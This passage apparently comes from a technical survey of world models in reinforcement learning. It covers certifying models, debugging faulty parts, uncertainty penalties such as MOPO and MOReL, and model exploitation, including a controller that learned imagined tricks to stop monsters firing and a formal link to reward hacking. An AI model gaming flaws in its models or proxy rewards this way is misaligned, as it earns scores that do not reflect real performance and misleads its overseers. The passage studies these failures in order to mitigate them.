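Here ε is the model's typical error in predicting value, after removing any error shared by all actions. Each α is the ratio of how often a policy takes an action to how often that action appears in the training data, with α* for the best policy and α_π for the planner. The double bars give the typical size of the difference between α* and α_π across the data, which is large when either policy relies on rarely recorded actions. If the planner always takes the action with the highest predicted value, the final term is zero or negative, so regret is at most ε times the double-bar term.

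Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so Kim and colleagues compare the planner with each fixed action b instead. Their certificate is

(predicted gain over b) − ε × ‖α_b − α_π‖.

Suppose the model predicts that the planner's action will beat b by 0.1, and ε is 0.02. If each action makes up half of the data, the difference in support is 2 and the certificate is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06. If b makes up 1% of the data and the planner's action the other 99%, the difference is about 10 and the certificate is about −0.1, so the predicted gain is too small to trust. Kim and colleagues certify a model if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every b. The certificate uses estimates of both quantities and assumes that no hidden confounder influenced the recorded actions.

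In a simulation of a robot pushing blocks on a table, 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest, on a scale where 0 is the best action and 1 is a random one. Choosing the same share of decisions by how closely the generated frames matched real ones selected worse decisions, with a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

The certificate works partly because it distinguishes well-supported models from badly supported ones. Its correlation with regret was −0.67 overall but −0.40 among the decisions of a single model. That is still much stronger than the frame comparison's within-model correlation of about −0.03.

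The reason a model fails the test suggests a remedy. Kim and colleagues combine the certificate with three remedies in a procedure called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore). *Upweighting* gives rarely recorded actions more weight in training. *Rollout* generates more imagined futures before the agent chooses an action. *Exploring* collects new recordings of the missing actions. The table gives average regret in four settings, by the share of recordings that depart from one default action.

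| Share of other actions | No remedy | Upweight only | More rollouts only | New data only | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Not collected | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.12 | Not collected | 0.11 |

More rollouts average out random variation between imagined futures, but they can't correct a model that is consistently wrong. Upweighting makes chosen examples count more in training, so it needs at least a few of them to work with. It can also add noise to training, which can make a model worse if it was already well supported by data. When an action is almost absent from the data, only new recordings help much.

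Those recordings have to show the right actions. On the block-pushing task, adding 300 clips chosen to cover missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 clips from the original source, or from wherever the model was most uncertain, cut it only to 0.38. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions cut it to 0.31, almost as much as targeting the missing ones, because nearly every action was missing.

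### Efficient on one task, wrong on the next

If somebody asks the delivery robot to photograph slide 40, Model A becomes useless and Model B becomes excellent, though neither model has changed. A designer who fits a model to one task gets a smaller model that is easier to learn, but can't reuse it for other tasks.

Grimm and colleagues proved an exact form of this trade-off. Each new task adds value functions that the model has to update correctly, and each added function can rule out some of the simplified models. Only the true model works for every possible task. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model.

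Even within one task, a model may need to be accurate for more than the agent's current policy. MuZero's training, for example, fits the model to the way the agent plays now, and a better way of playing in effect puts the model to a new use. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) loosens the original requirement that every update match, and requires only that the model give each policy the right value in the end. But to guarantee optimal planning, the model must do this for every deterministic policy, including those the agent has never tried.

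Yu and colleagues therefore argue against judging world models by a single score. A model used to compare finished policies needs to rank them correctly, one used for planning needs to respond to actions and stay accurate over long rollouts, and one that generates training data should be judged by whether the trained system improves. A designer who expects new tasks can make a reasonable compromise by training a broad model and giving extra weight to the events that matter now. In Wang and colleagues' grid, the best learned model gave extra weight to picking up the key and opening the door. It succeeded 79% of the time, against 75% for a model with equal weights. This small difference could be chance, but the model kept all its other knowledge.

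### Finding the faulty part

Three of the faulty drug programs described at the start withheld the drug from everyone, so their choices could not show which part was wrong. We can find the faulty part by correcting one part at a time and checking whether the choices change. If we give each program the true severity of every patient's illness, only the program with the other clinic's figure starts treating severe cases. The program that misread the hospital's records changes its choices only when we give it the drug's true effect.

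The same approach works for learned models wherever engineers have a simulator or can repeat a trial.

| Test | Telling result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Swap each action for one from another recording | Prediction error hardly rises | The model ignores actions |
| Supply the true present state | Decisions improve | Encoder or belief |
| Supply the true dynamics | Decisions improve | Dynamics model |
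| Supply the true reward | Decisions improve | Reward model or measure of success |
| Score a plan that works | It scores better than every plan the planner tried | Search |

Cheung and He's action swap multiplied the prediction error by 29 on the block task and 16 on a navigation task, but only by 2 on the cube task. The cube model also predicted less accurately than a baseline that assumes everything keeps moving at the same speed. Cheung and He then trained a decoder to read physical positions from the codes of real images, and applied it to both the real and the predicted next image. On the cube task, 99.7% of the error was already present when they decoded the real image, so nearly all of the measured error came from encoding or decoding, and better dynamics could hardly have reduced it.

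Giving a planner the true dynamics sometimes improves its results greatly. In one small planning problem from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 with the true rules and 0 with a language model predicting each next state, while a simple heuristic with no model scored 5. Wrong predictions may not explain the whole loss, because the planner using the language model looked only two steps ahead instead of three, and some of the language model's replies were unreadable. But in *IMWM* (2026), true dynamics barely helped on two visual planning tasks, and on one of them the planner did slightly worse. The planner was failing to find good plans that could have been identified using its model.

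Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tell these failures apart by giving the planner's own scoring rule a plan that works. On the block task, in 29 of one model's 34 failures, the rule scored that plan higher than everything the planner had tried, so the search was at fault. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the rule never scored the working plan higher. It could separate success from failure when it scored real outcomes (0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all when it scored predicted ones (0.54), so the prediction was at fault. Averaging stretches of similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

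The scoring rule can also be the weak part. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a planner that minimizes the distance between its predicted latent state and the goal's. The predictions stayed good for much longer than the planner needed. But beyond a certain distance from the goal, moving further away made the two latent states more alike, so a plan that led away from the goal could improve its score.

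The part that causes failures differs across these studies, and it can change within a single task. When Jia and colleagues placed the block's goal twice as far away, half of one planner's failures became scoring failures. An engineer has to repeat the tests whenever the task or the model changes.

Testing one substitution at a time can also miss a fault. A drug program that has both the share of severe cases and the forecast for untreated patients wrong would still treat nobody if only one were corrected. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, therefore try many combinations. They take a recording from the real environment, replace the real dynamics with the model's at chosen steps, and average the effect of replacing each step on the final score across these combinations.

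In one test, a policy for the game Pong scored 21 in its model but 15 in a version of the game whose screen sometimes went black. Only two of the 15 blackouts in the recording caused the loss, and they happened more than 50 steps before the points were lost. The method found them among about 1,860 steps by testing long stretches first, discarding those that made no difference and halving the rest. The model generates everything after a replay departs from the recording, so the method needs no further access to the real environment, but its results are only as reliable as the model's predictions.

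## Model exploitation: planning into the model's mistakes

A policy can lose points when it happens to encounter an error in its model, as the Pong policy did when the screen went black. Planning makes this more likely because a planner searches for the action with the highest predicted value, and an error can make a bad action's predicted value high. *Model exploitation* means choosing actions that look good only because of such errors.

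### The best of many estimates

Suppose an agent has ten actions, all worth 0. Its model estimates each action's value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the planner picks the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages about 1.5.

| Number of actions, all worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
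|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, every figure in the table is multiplied by σ. Jia and colleagues use the approximation σ√(2 ln N) for N candidates. It is too high for short lists (2.1σ instead of 1.54σ for ten actions), but it correctly implies that the overestimate grows slowly as N increases.

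Accurate estimates are at a disadvantage here. If the model's estimate for one of the ten actions were exact, the planner would choose that action only when the other nine estimates were all too low. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates the chance of this in the equivalent case of bidders at an auction as about one in 500.

The agent in this example is disappointed but loses nothing, because every action was worth the same. It can lose when the true values differ. Write V(a) for the true value of an action, V̂(a) for the model's estimate, a* for the best action and â for the one the planner picks. The planner picked â because V̂(â) is at least as high as V̂(a*), so

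V(a*) − V(â) ≤ [V(a*) − V̂(a*)] + [V̂(â) − V(â)].

The loss is at most the amount by which the model underrates the best action plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on a planner for self-driving cars, points out that only these two errors matter. A low average error over all the candidate actions therefore does not guarantee a small loss if the error on the chosen one is large.

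Differences in true value also make the estimates more useful. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values differ more. Suppose a planner rates 1,000 actions, and the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-rated action has an estimated value of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. That is a large overestimate, but the action is still far better than a typical one, and better than the average of 1.1 the planner would get by searching only ten actions.

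Searching more candidates can make the result worse when the model's errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose 90% of the candidates are familiar actions worth 1 point, which the model estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 10% are unfamiliar actions worth 0 points, which it estimates with a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidates | Chance of picking an unfamiliar action | Average points earned |
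|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | Almost 0 |

The model's average error is the same in every row, but with 1,000 candidates, the best unfamiliar action looks worth 2.5 points on average and the best familiar one only 1.3. *SAFER* warns that real planners also tend to select candidates that the training data do not cover.

The usual checks may not reveal that a choice exploits a model's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data, the data come from a randomised experiment, and analysts use separate data to choose a treatment and to evaluate it. The model is a straight line fitted to a nonlinear effect. The treatment with the highest predicted benefit lies where data are sparse, and its real benefit is zero. A second model fitted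 in the same way would lead to the same choice, because it would have the same error.

### The monsters that never fired

The best-known early case comes from the second game in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained a controller entirely inside the model.

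In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the model's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

To address this, they made the imagined game less predictable by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness the model adds to each prediction.

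| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one, which the added randomness had made harder. Higher temperatures made the imagined game too hard to learn from.

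At the 0.10 setting, the model could not switch from a scene without fireballs to one with them, so the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. This made the whole imagined game too easy. The agent didn't need to search for a flaw, so the results at this setting are not a pure case of exploitation.

The imagined scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, but the real scores peak in the middle, so finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

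### When the model and the world rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which Logan Bhamidipaty and colleagues published in May 2026, gives the problem a formal definition. Let J_T(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average when the transition probabilities are T. Two sets of transition probabilities, T and T′, are *exploitable* if the agent has two available policies, π and π′, such that

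J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Model exploitation occurs when one policy has a higher expected return than another under the model T′ but a lower one in the real world T. This is the definition of reward hacking, with a wrong transition model in place of a wrong reward.

Suppose the robot that earns 1 point for each step on its charging dock can hold its position with a brake or a clamp. The brake always works. With the clamp, the robot has a 1% chance of rolling off at each step, and it cannot get back. The model has swapped the brake's and the clamp's chances of failure. None of its probabilities is wrong by more than one percentage point, but it predicts a higher total reward for always using the clamp than for always using the brake.

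The main theorem covers agents that can make small changes to their action probabilities in any direction. For such an agent, a model avoids exploitation only if it ranks all policies in the same order as their performance in the world, or gives every policy the same value.

The proof, like the one for reward hacking, compares the direction of change that raises the real total fastest with the one that raises the modelled total fastest. The model ranks every pair of policies correctly if and only if the two directions agree everywhere.

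A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards but not of the transition probabilities, so the new proof relies on another fact, that this value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the two directions agree throughout even a small region of policies, they must therefore agree everywhere, so the theorem still applies to an agent restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

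Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose a model ranks a worse policy above a better one. In the real environment, we can define a proxy reward for something the worse policy does more often than the better one. The proxy then ranks the two policies in the same wrong order as the model.

An error in the world model can't always reproduce the effect of an error in the reward. Suppose a robot should press button A, but its proxy reward is higher for pressing button B. The proxy ranks "always press B" above "always press A", which is reward hacking. But if the true reward depends only on which button the robot presses, a world model's mistakes about what happens afterwards can't reverse the true ranking of these two policies.

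### Small policy sets and the safe horizon

Restricting an agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety. The robot with a brake and a clamp has only two policies, and its model still ranks the worse one higher.

For most short lists of policies, some proxy reward ranks the policies differently from the true reward but is still unhackable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that transition models have no such guarantee. Their counterexample has three policies. One earns a point at every step wherever it goes, one never earns anything, and the third always falls in between. Every transition model ranks these three correctly, so no safe model with a different ranking exists. The counterexample is hardly alarming, since nothing in it can be exploited. The paper leaves open which short lists are safe in general.

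They also offer a positive result by ignoring small reversals. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they disagree about a pair of policies and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε points. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

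The effective horizon is the total that an agent would get from 1 point at every step with discount factor γ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives

H = ½ (2 + √400) = 11,

which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

The dock robot's horizon of 11 is exactly at this limit. Always braking earns 11 points and always clamping earns 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10, so the robot loses 1 point because of the model's mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 and the robot loses about 50 points from the same mistake. The safe horizon grows only slowly as the model improves. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 11 to about 33.

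The formula comes from a tight version of the simulation lemma and is just as hard to apply to a learned model of a large environment.

### Will a planner find the reversal?

The theorem proves only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The planner may never compare those two policies, the difference between them may be small, and the policy the model ranks highest may still be a good one. Even in the result for nearly optimal policies, which sounds the most worrying, choosing the wrong policy loses at most ε points if every available policy is within ε points of the best.

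The paper gives two exploitable models of a three-state environment with an effective horizon of 10, and their largest reversals differ greatly in size. In the first, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66 points. In the second, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35 points. The safe-horizon formula could guarantee only that reversals were no larger than about 8.8 points in the first model and 8.5 in the second.

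The theorem shows that a designer cannot guarantee that a slightly imperfect model will never mislead a planner. Whether a particular planner is misled depends on how hard it searches and where the model's errors are. The best-of-many arithmetic describes this better than the theorem does, but it assumes a fixed list of candidates, whereas many planners generate new candidates close to the best ones so far. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their formulas as predictions to test rather than as guarantees.

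### Imagined grasps

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a network called RP1 to improve plans, and it exploited its world model. RP1 starts with a plan to do nothing and revises it eight times. Before each revision, the world model predicts where the plan would lead, and a value function estimates how far that is from the goal. Training rewarded revisions that reduced the estimated distance, while the world model stayed fixed.

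In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it. Sommer and Schilling examined the failures and found plans in which the gripper missed the cube, but LeWM, one of their two world models, had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search could not have fixed this, because these plans scored well under LeWM's predictions.

Sommer and Schilling corrected the model instead. They ran the trained planners in the simulator, mixed 3,600 of the resulting episodes with an equal share of the original demonstrations, trained the world model further on the mixture, and then retrained RP1. This follows the loop in Sutton's Dyna architecture.

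| World model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% |

A robot that did nothing would have scored 56%, because many test goals need little or no movement. The improvement for PLDM is substantial, removing more than half of its failures. The improvement for LeWM is small for a test on 150 tasks, although the imagined grasps became much rarer. The comparison does not separate the effect of the planner's own failures from the effect of having more data.

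On the tasks used to choose between versions, a second round of the procedure raised PLDM's success rate from 83% to 90% but did not improve LeWM's. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that nobody yet knows how to predict when it will return.

RP1 needs only nine rollouts to make a decision. A standard planner in the same study, which repeatedly samples plans and concentrates on the best, needs 9,000. Considering few candidates at decision time therefore does not protect against exploitation if the planner has already learned in training which plans the model rates highly. Exploitation did not make RP1 a bad planner overall. The standard planner succeeded only 80% of the time with LeWM and the same kind of value function.

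### Asking which prediction looks real

Collecting real failures can be expensive or dangerous. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose repairing a model with human judgements of its predictions, reasoning that people can easily spot an object passing through a wall even if they couldn't do the agent's task themselves.

RENEW asks people which imagined run is more realistic, rather than which did the task better. Suppose one imagined robot crosses a maze in seven steps and another does it in three by going through a wall. Someone asked which did the task better may choose the second, and training on that answer would reinforce the model's error.

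The method turns each answer directly into a correction of the world model. If the model gives probability p₀ to one transition and p₁ to another, the method treats

p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

as the chance that a person would call the first more realistic. Suppose the model gives 0.2 to stopping at a wall and 0.6 to passing through it. The predicted chance that a person prefers stopping is 25%. When the person does prefer it, training raises the first probability relative to the second. To avoid wasting questions on what the model already knows, RENEW trains several models and asks mostly about situations where they disagree.

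On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers to targeted questions raised the model's accuracy at predicting transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, targeted questions improved the model, while random ones made it worse.

These results fall well short of showing that people could repair a model in practice. A program that knew the true transitions gave all the answers, without the fatigue or mistakes expected of people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and disagreement between models, not whether a planner would exploit the repaired model less. Preferences also carry little information. A model trained on preferences alone needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

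People would also miss some errors that matter. If the model can produce pictures, an observer could reject an imagined step in which a cube jumps into a gripper, but no one could tell from a few imagined steps that a clamp slips 1% of the time and a brake never slips.

### A planner that exploited little

Exploitation is not always visible in practice. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for it in an agent that had to swing up a two-part pendulum. They compared the model's predicted rewards with the rewards the agent received, over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, and found only small differences.

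They suggest two reasons. The agent predicted only a short way ahead, and it made a new plan after every step, so it never followed a mistaken plan for long. The limited search may be a third reason. This version of Dream-MPC takes five plans close to what its policy would do and improves each one once, which requires 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for two other planners in the comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, Spieler and Behnke similarly suggest that staying close to the policy's usual actions makes the planner less likely to rely on the model's predictions for unfamiliar ones.

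The test provides little evidence about stronger planners or harder tasks. Dream-MPC averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on this task, so the model was accurately predicting mediocre behaviour. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, a related agent's value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. Errors in both directions do not look like simple exploitation, but they show that the pendulum result does not hold for every task.

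### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts | An accurate estimate of the value that comes after the rollout | The planner exploits errors in that estimate instead |
| Frequent replanning | Mistakes that become visible while the agent can still recover | The model makes the same wrong prediction again |
| Added randomness | Tricks that work only if the model's predictions are exact | The imagined task becomes too hard to learn |
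| Searching near recorded behaviour | Recordings that include good enough behaviour | The planner misses better plans, or finds errors close to the data |
| Retraining on the planner's own data | Failures that are affordable and informative | New errors appear elsewhere |
| Preferences about realism | Errors that people can see | Small errors in probabilities go unnoticed |

Short rollouts are the easiest remedy to adopt, and the safe-horizon theorem supports them. Spieler and Behnke also found that planning further ahead lowered performance on some tasks. But the theorem's guarantee depends on giving less weight to distant rewards. If those rewards still matter, an agent using short rollouts has to estimate them with a value function, and its planner can choose plans that end in states the value function overrates.

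Replanning corrects the agent's belief about its current state and does not correct the model. A robot that misses a cube can see that its gripper is empty, but if its model still predicts that the same movement will pick up the cube, the robot may repeat it. Replanning also comes too late for the robot that has rolled off its dock.

Keeping the search near the data is sensible, but it doesn't always prevent model exploitation. Sommer and Schilling limited every action in a plan to within 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated actions, and RP1 still exploited the imagined grasps. A sequence of individually ordinary actions can still lead to states that never appear in the demonstrations.

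Retraining is the most direct remedy because the planner tends to choose actions the model overrates, and trying them produces the data needed to correct it. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended repeatedly acting, collecting data and retraining for any task too complex to learn from random play. The number of failures needed to correct the model depends on how well it generalises. In the example with ten worthless actions, trying the top-rated one teaches the model that it is worth 0, but the next one still looks worth about 1.0. About half of the estimates are above 0, so the agent has to try about five actions before none looks better than it is, or about 500 if there are 1,000 actions. A model that generalises could learn from failed grasps that a grasp fails whenever the gripper misses, which would correct a whole class of predictions at once.

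An agent that must avoid such failures needs a way to recognise doubtful predictions before acting on them. The most common approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score, but this helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model's predictions are wrong.

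## Overconfidence: models that do not know where they are wrong

Estimating a model's uncertainty is hard because its predictions can look equally confident whether or not the training data support them. A dynamics model may give a 99% chance of success to a grasp that appears a thousand times in its training data, and the same chance to a grasp unlike any in the data.

### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

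A model is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An overconfident model might give a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. Engineers often measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into ten groups by stated probability, then averaging the groups' gaps between stated probability and actual frequency, with larger groups given more weight. This average is called the *expected calibration error*.

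Besides calibration, a planner needs *discrimination*, which means higher confidence in predictions that turn out right than in those that turn out wrong. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

Squared error rewards both. The prediction that minimises expected squared error is the mean. When an outcome is recorded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability of a 1, so a model scores best by predicting the true probability.

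Suppose a program knows that coin A is fair. Nobody has tossed coin B, and the program treats every possible bias of B as equally likely. It gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin. Its uncertainty about A is *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from randomness in the world, and more tosses won't reduce it. Much of its uncertainty about B is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. After ten heads in a row from B, the program should raise B's chance of heads to 11/12, or about 92%.

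If θ is a coin's chance of heads, and Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the variance of the next toss splits into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part:

Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

For A the parts are 1/4 and 0, and for B they are 1/6 and 1/12. Both add up to 1/4, so a single prediction can't reveal the difference.

Suppose coin A is known to be fair, while coin B's probability of heads is unknown and could equally be anything from 0 to 1. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for A and 1 in 11 for B, because a bias towards heads would affect every toss. An agent that stores only "50% per toss" and uses it to predict ten tosses will give 1 in 1,024 for both coins.

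The kind of uncertainty also depends on what information the model receives. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that a quantity a model can't infer from its inputs behaves like noise to it, even if a model with more information could learn it.

### Why prediction alone does not teach doubt

A training loss compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it does not directly constrain predictions for states and actions that nobody recorded. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as undefined there, because many different models fit the data equally well. A network will still output a prediction for those states and actions.

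Suppose a robot has pushed a door with forces between 1 and 3 newtons. A simple network trained on these pushes learns that the door has a 50% chance of opening at 2 newtons, and that the logarithm of the odds rises by 2 for each extra newton. It predicts an 88% chance at 3 newtons, which may be right. At 10 newtons it predicts 99.99999%, although a push that hard might break the hinge. Because the network extends the same trend beyond the forces it was trained on, its confidence grows with distance from the data.

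Some networks also estimate their own error, but they learn to do this from the same recordings. The estimate can reflect how noisy the recorded pushes were. At 10 newtons, though, it is an extrapolation, like the prediction itself.

### Three ways to estimate ignorance

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of several networks on the same recordings. Each network starts from different random weights and often trains on its own random sample of the data. Engineers then give every network the same state and action and measure how much the predictions differ. Training makes the predictions similar where there are data, but the networks' random differences can remain elsewhere, so a wide spread suggests epistemic uncertainty. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on plays of one slot machine, and its spread was about ten times larger for a second machine that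 was not in the data.

A method that takes less compute is to run one generative model from different starting noise and compare its predictions, as Hansen and Wang did for one of their hallucination signals. This method can confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, because even a perfect model of coin A would give varying predictions, and a badly overconfident model of coin B might predict heads every time.

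*Bayesian averaging* keeps several rival models and weights each by how plausible it is given the data D:

P(m | D) ∝ P(D | m) P(m).

Here P(m) is the plausibility of model m before seeing the data. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest average reward across the models. Because new observations change the weights, this policy can include actions that test which model is right. Nobody can list every possible model of a realistic environment, so Ni and colleagues use an ensemble as a rough substitute and give each member equal weight.

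### Penalties and halts

Two papers from 2020 turned these estimates into rules for *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recordings and can't try anything out.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if u is never below the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised score in the model is a lower bound on what it would earn in reality. A policy that scores well must then actually be good.

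Suppose a delivery robot has five models, and each predicts the points it would earn on two routes.

| Route | Five predictions | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Shortcut | 3, 9, 11, 12, 15 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

With no penalty or a penalty weight of 1, the robot takes the shortcut. With a weight of 2, it takes the ramp.

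MOPO's guarantee doesn't provide a practical value for λ. With rewards of up to 1 point and a discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical λ is 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 would subtract 0.99 points from the reward at every step. Yu and colleagues instead set λ by hand. For the error estimate u, they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee.

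*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a detector that labels each combination of state and action as known or unknown. In the model, any unknown action leads to a halt state, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the practical detector labels an action unknown if the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 5 points, the robot's ramp would be known, because the predictions for the ramp differ by at most 2. Those for the shortcut differ by up to 12, so taking it would lead to the halt state.

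The MOReL guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the starting states are known, and next-state probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01 wherever the detector marks the model as reliable. The guarantee then limits how much the model can overestimate a policy's score to 1.8 points if the discount factor is 0.9, but only to 198 points if it is 0.99, where the best possible score is 100.

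MOPO's softer penalty lets an agent cross a short unfamiliar stretch if the reward beyond it is large enough. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on the new task. A planner without the penalty averaged 14, and MOPO averaged 2,531. The penalty didn't help on a benchmark with a one-legged hopping robot and mostly good recordings, where MOPO scored 24, the version without a penalty scored 56, and copying the recorded behaviour scored 112.

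### What happened on robots

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied a MOPO-style penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The penalty was based on disagreement among five prediction heads.

With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high imagined rewards but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or couldn't walk. At 2 or above, the robot often stood still, while a value of 1 worked. Li and colleagues also trained a walking policy from about an hour of recordings of the physical robot, without a physics simulator, and ran it on the hardware.

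Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, later tested the released version of this model. Over 100 predicted steps, the disagreement ranked errors well (its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90), but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if errors follow a bell curve and the spread is calibrated.

Singh found several causes. The five heads share most of one network, so they can disagree only about what the shared part passes on. The software also feeds their average prediction back to every head at each step, which keeps their differences from building up over a rollout. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%.

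The heads' separate estimates of randomness had collapsed for a simpler reason. The loss draws a random prediction μ + σε, where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and squares its error. On average this equals

(y − μ)² + σ²,

which is smallest when σ is zero. Training therefore rewards the network for reporting no randomness at all.

A larger λ can correct for a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but if the spread shrinks relative to the error as the rollout goes on, late steps are still penalized too little. Singh trained no policies, so the effect on a robot's performance is unknown.

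### When every member agrees and is wrong

An ensemble can have worse failures than getting the scale wrong. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors for a task in which a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block, then changed the simulated world partway through.

| Change | Physical prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The floor becomes slippery | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
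| Contact friction rises from 0 to 2 | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Something shoves the block 80 pixels | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |

Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of slippery runs.

The disagreement mostly followed how much the block was moving. The predictors received the pusher's velocity as an input but did not use the block's responses to earlier pushes, which would have revealed a change in friction. All three had learned to leave out this evidence, so it did not make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. The study covers one task, and its predictors had much less training than the released model they were based on, but Khan and Šiljak checked the results that depended on this difference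 against the released model.

Even without any change in the world, disagreement between ensemble members ranked errors well only one step ahead (a correlation of 0.56) and did little better than chance over a long rollout. Singh's result was much better at 100 steps, but Singh's model predicts joint angles and velocities, while Khan and Šiljak's predicts image codes. Khan and Šiljak cite work by Berger and colleagues suggesting that methods developed for models like Singh's don't carry over to models like theirs. In Berger's models, long rollouts drifted towards familiar regions of the latent space, where the members agreed again even though the prediction had moved further from the truth.

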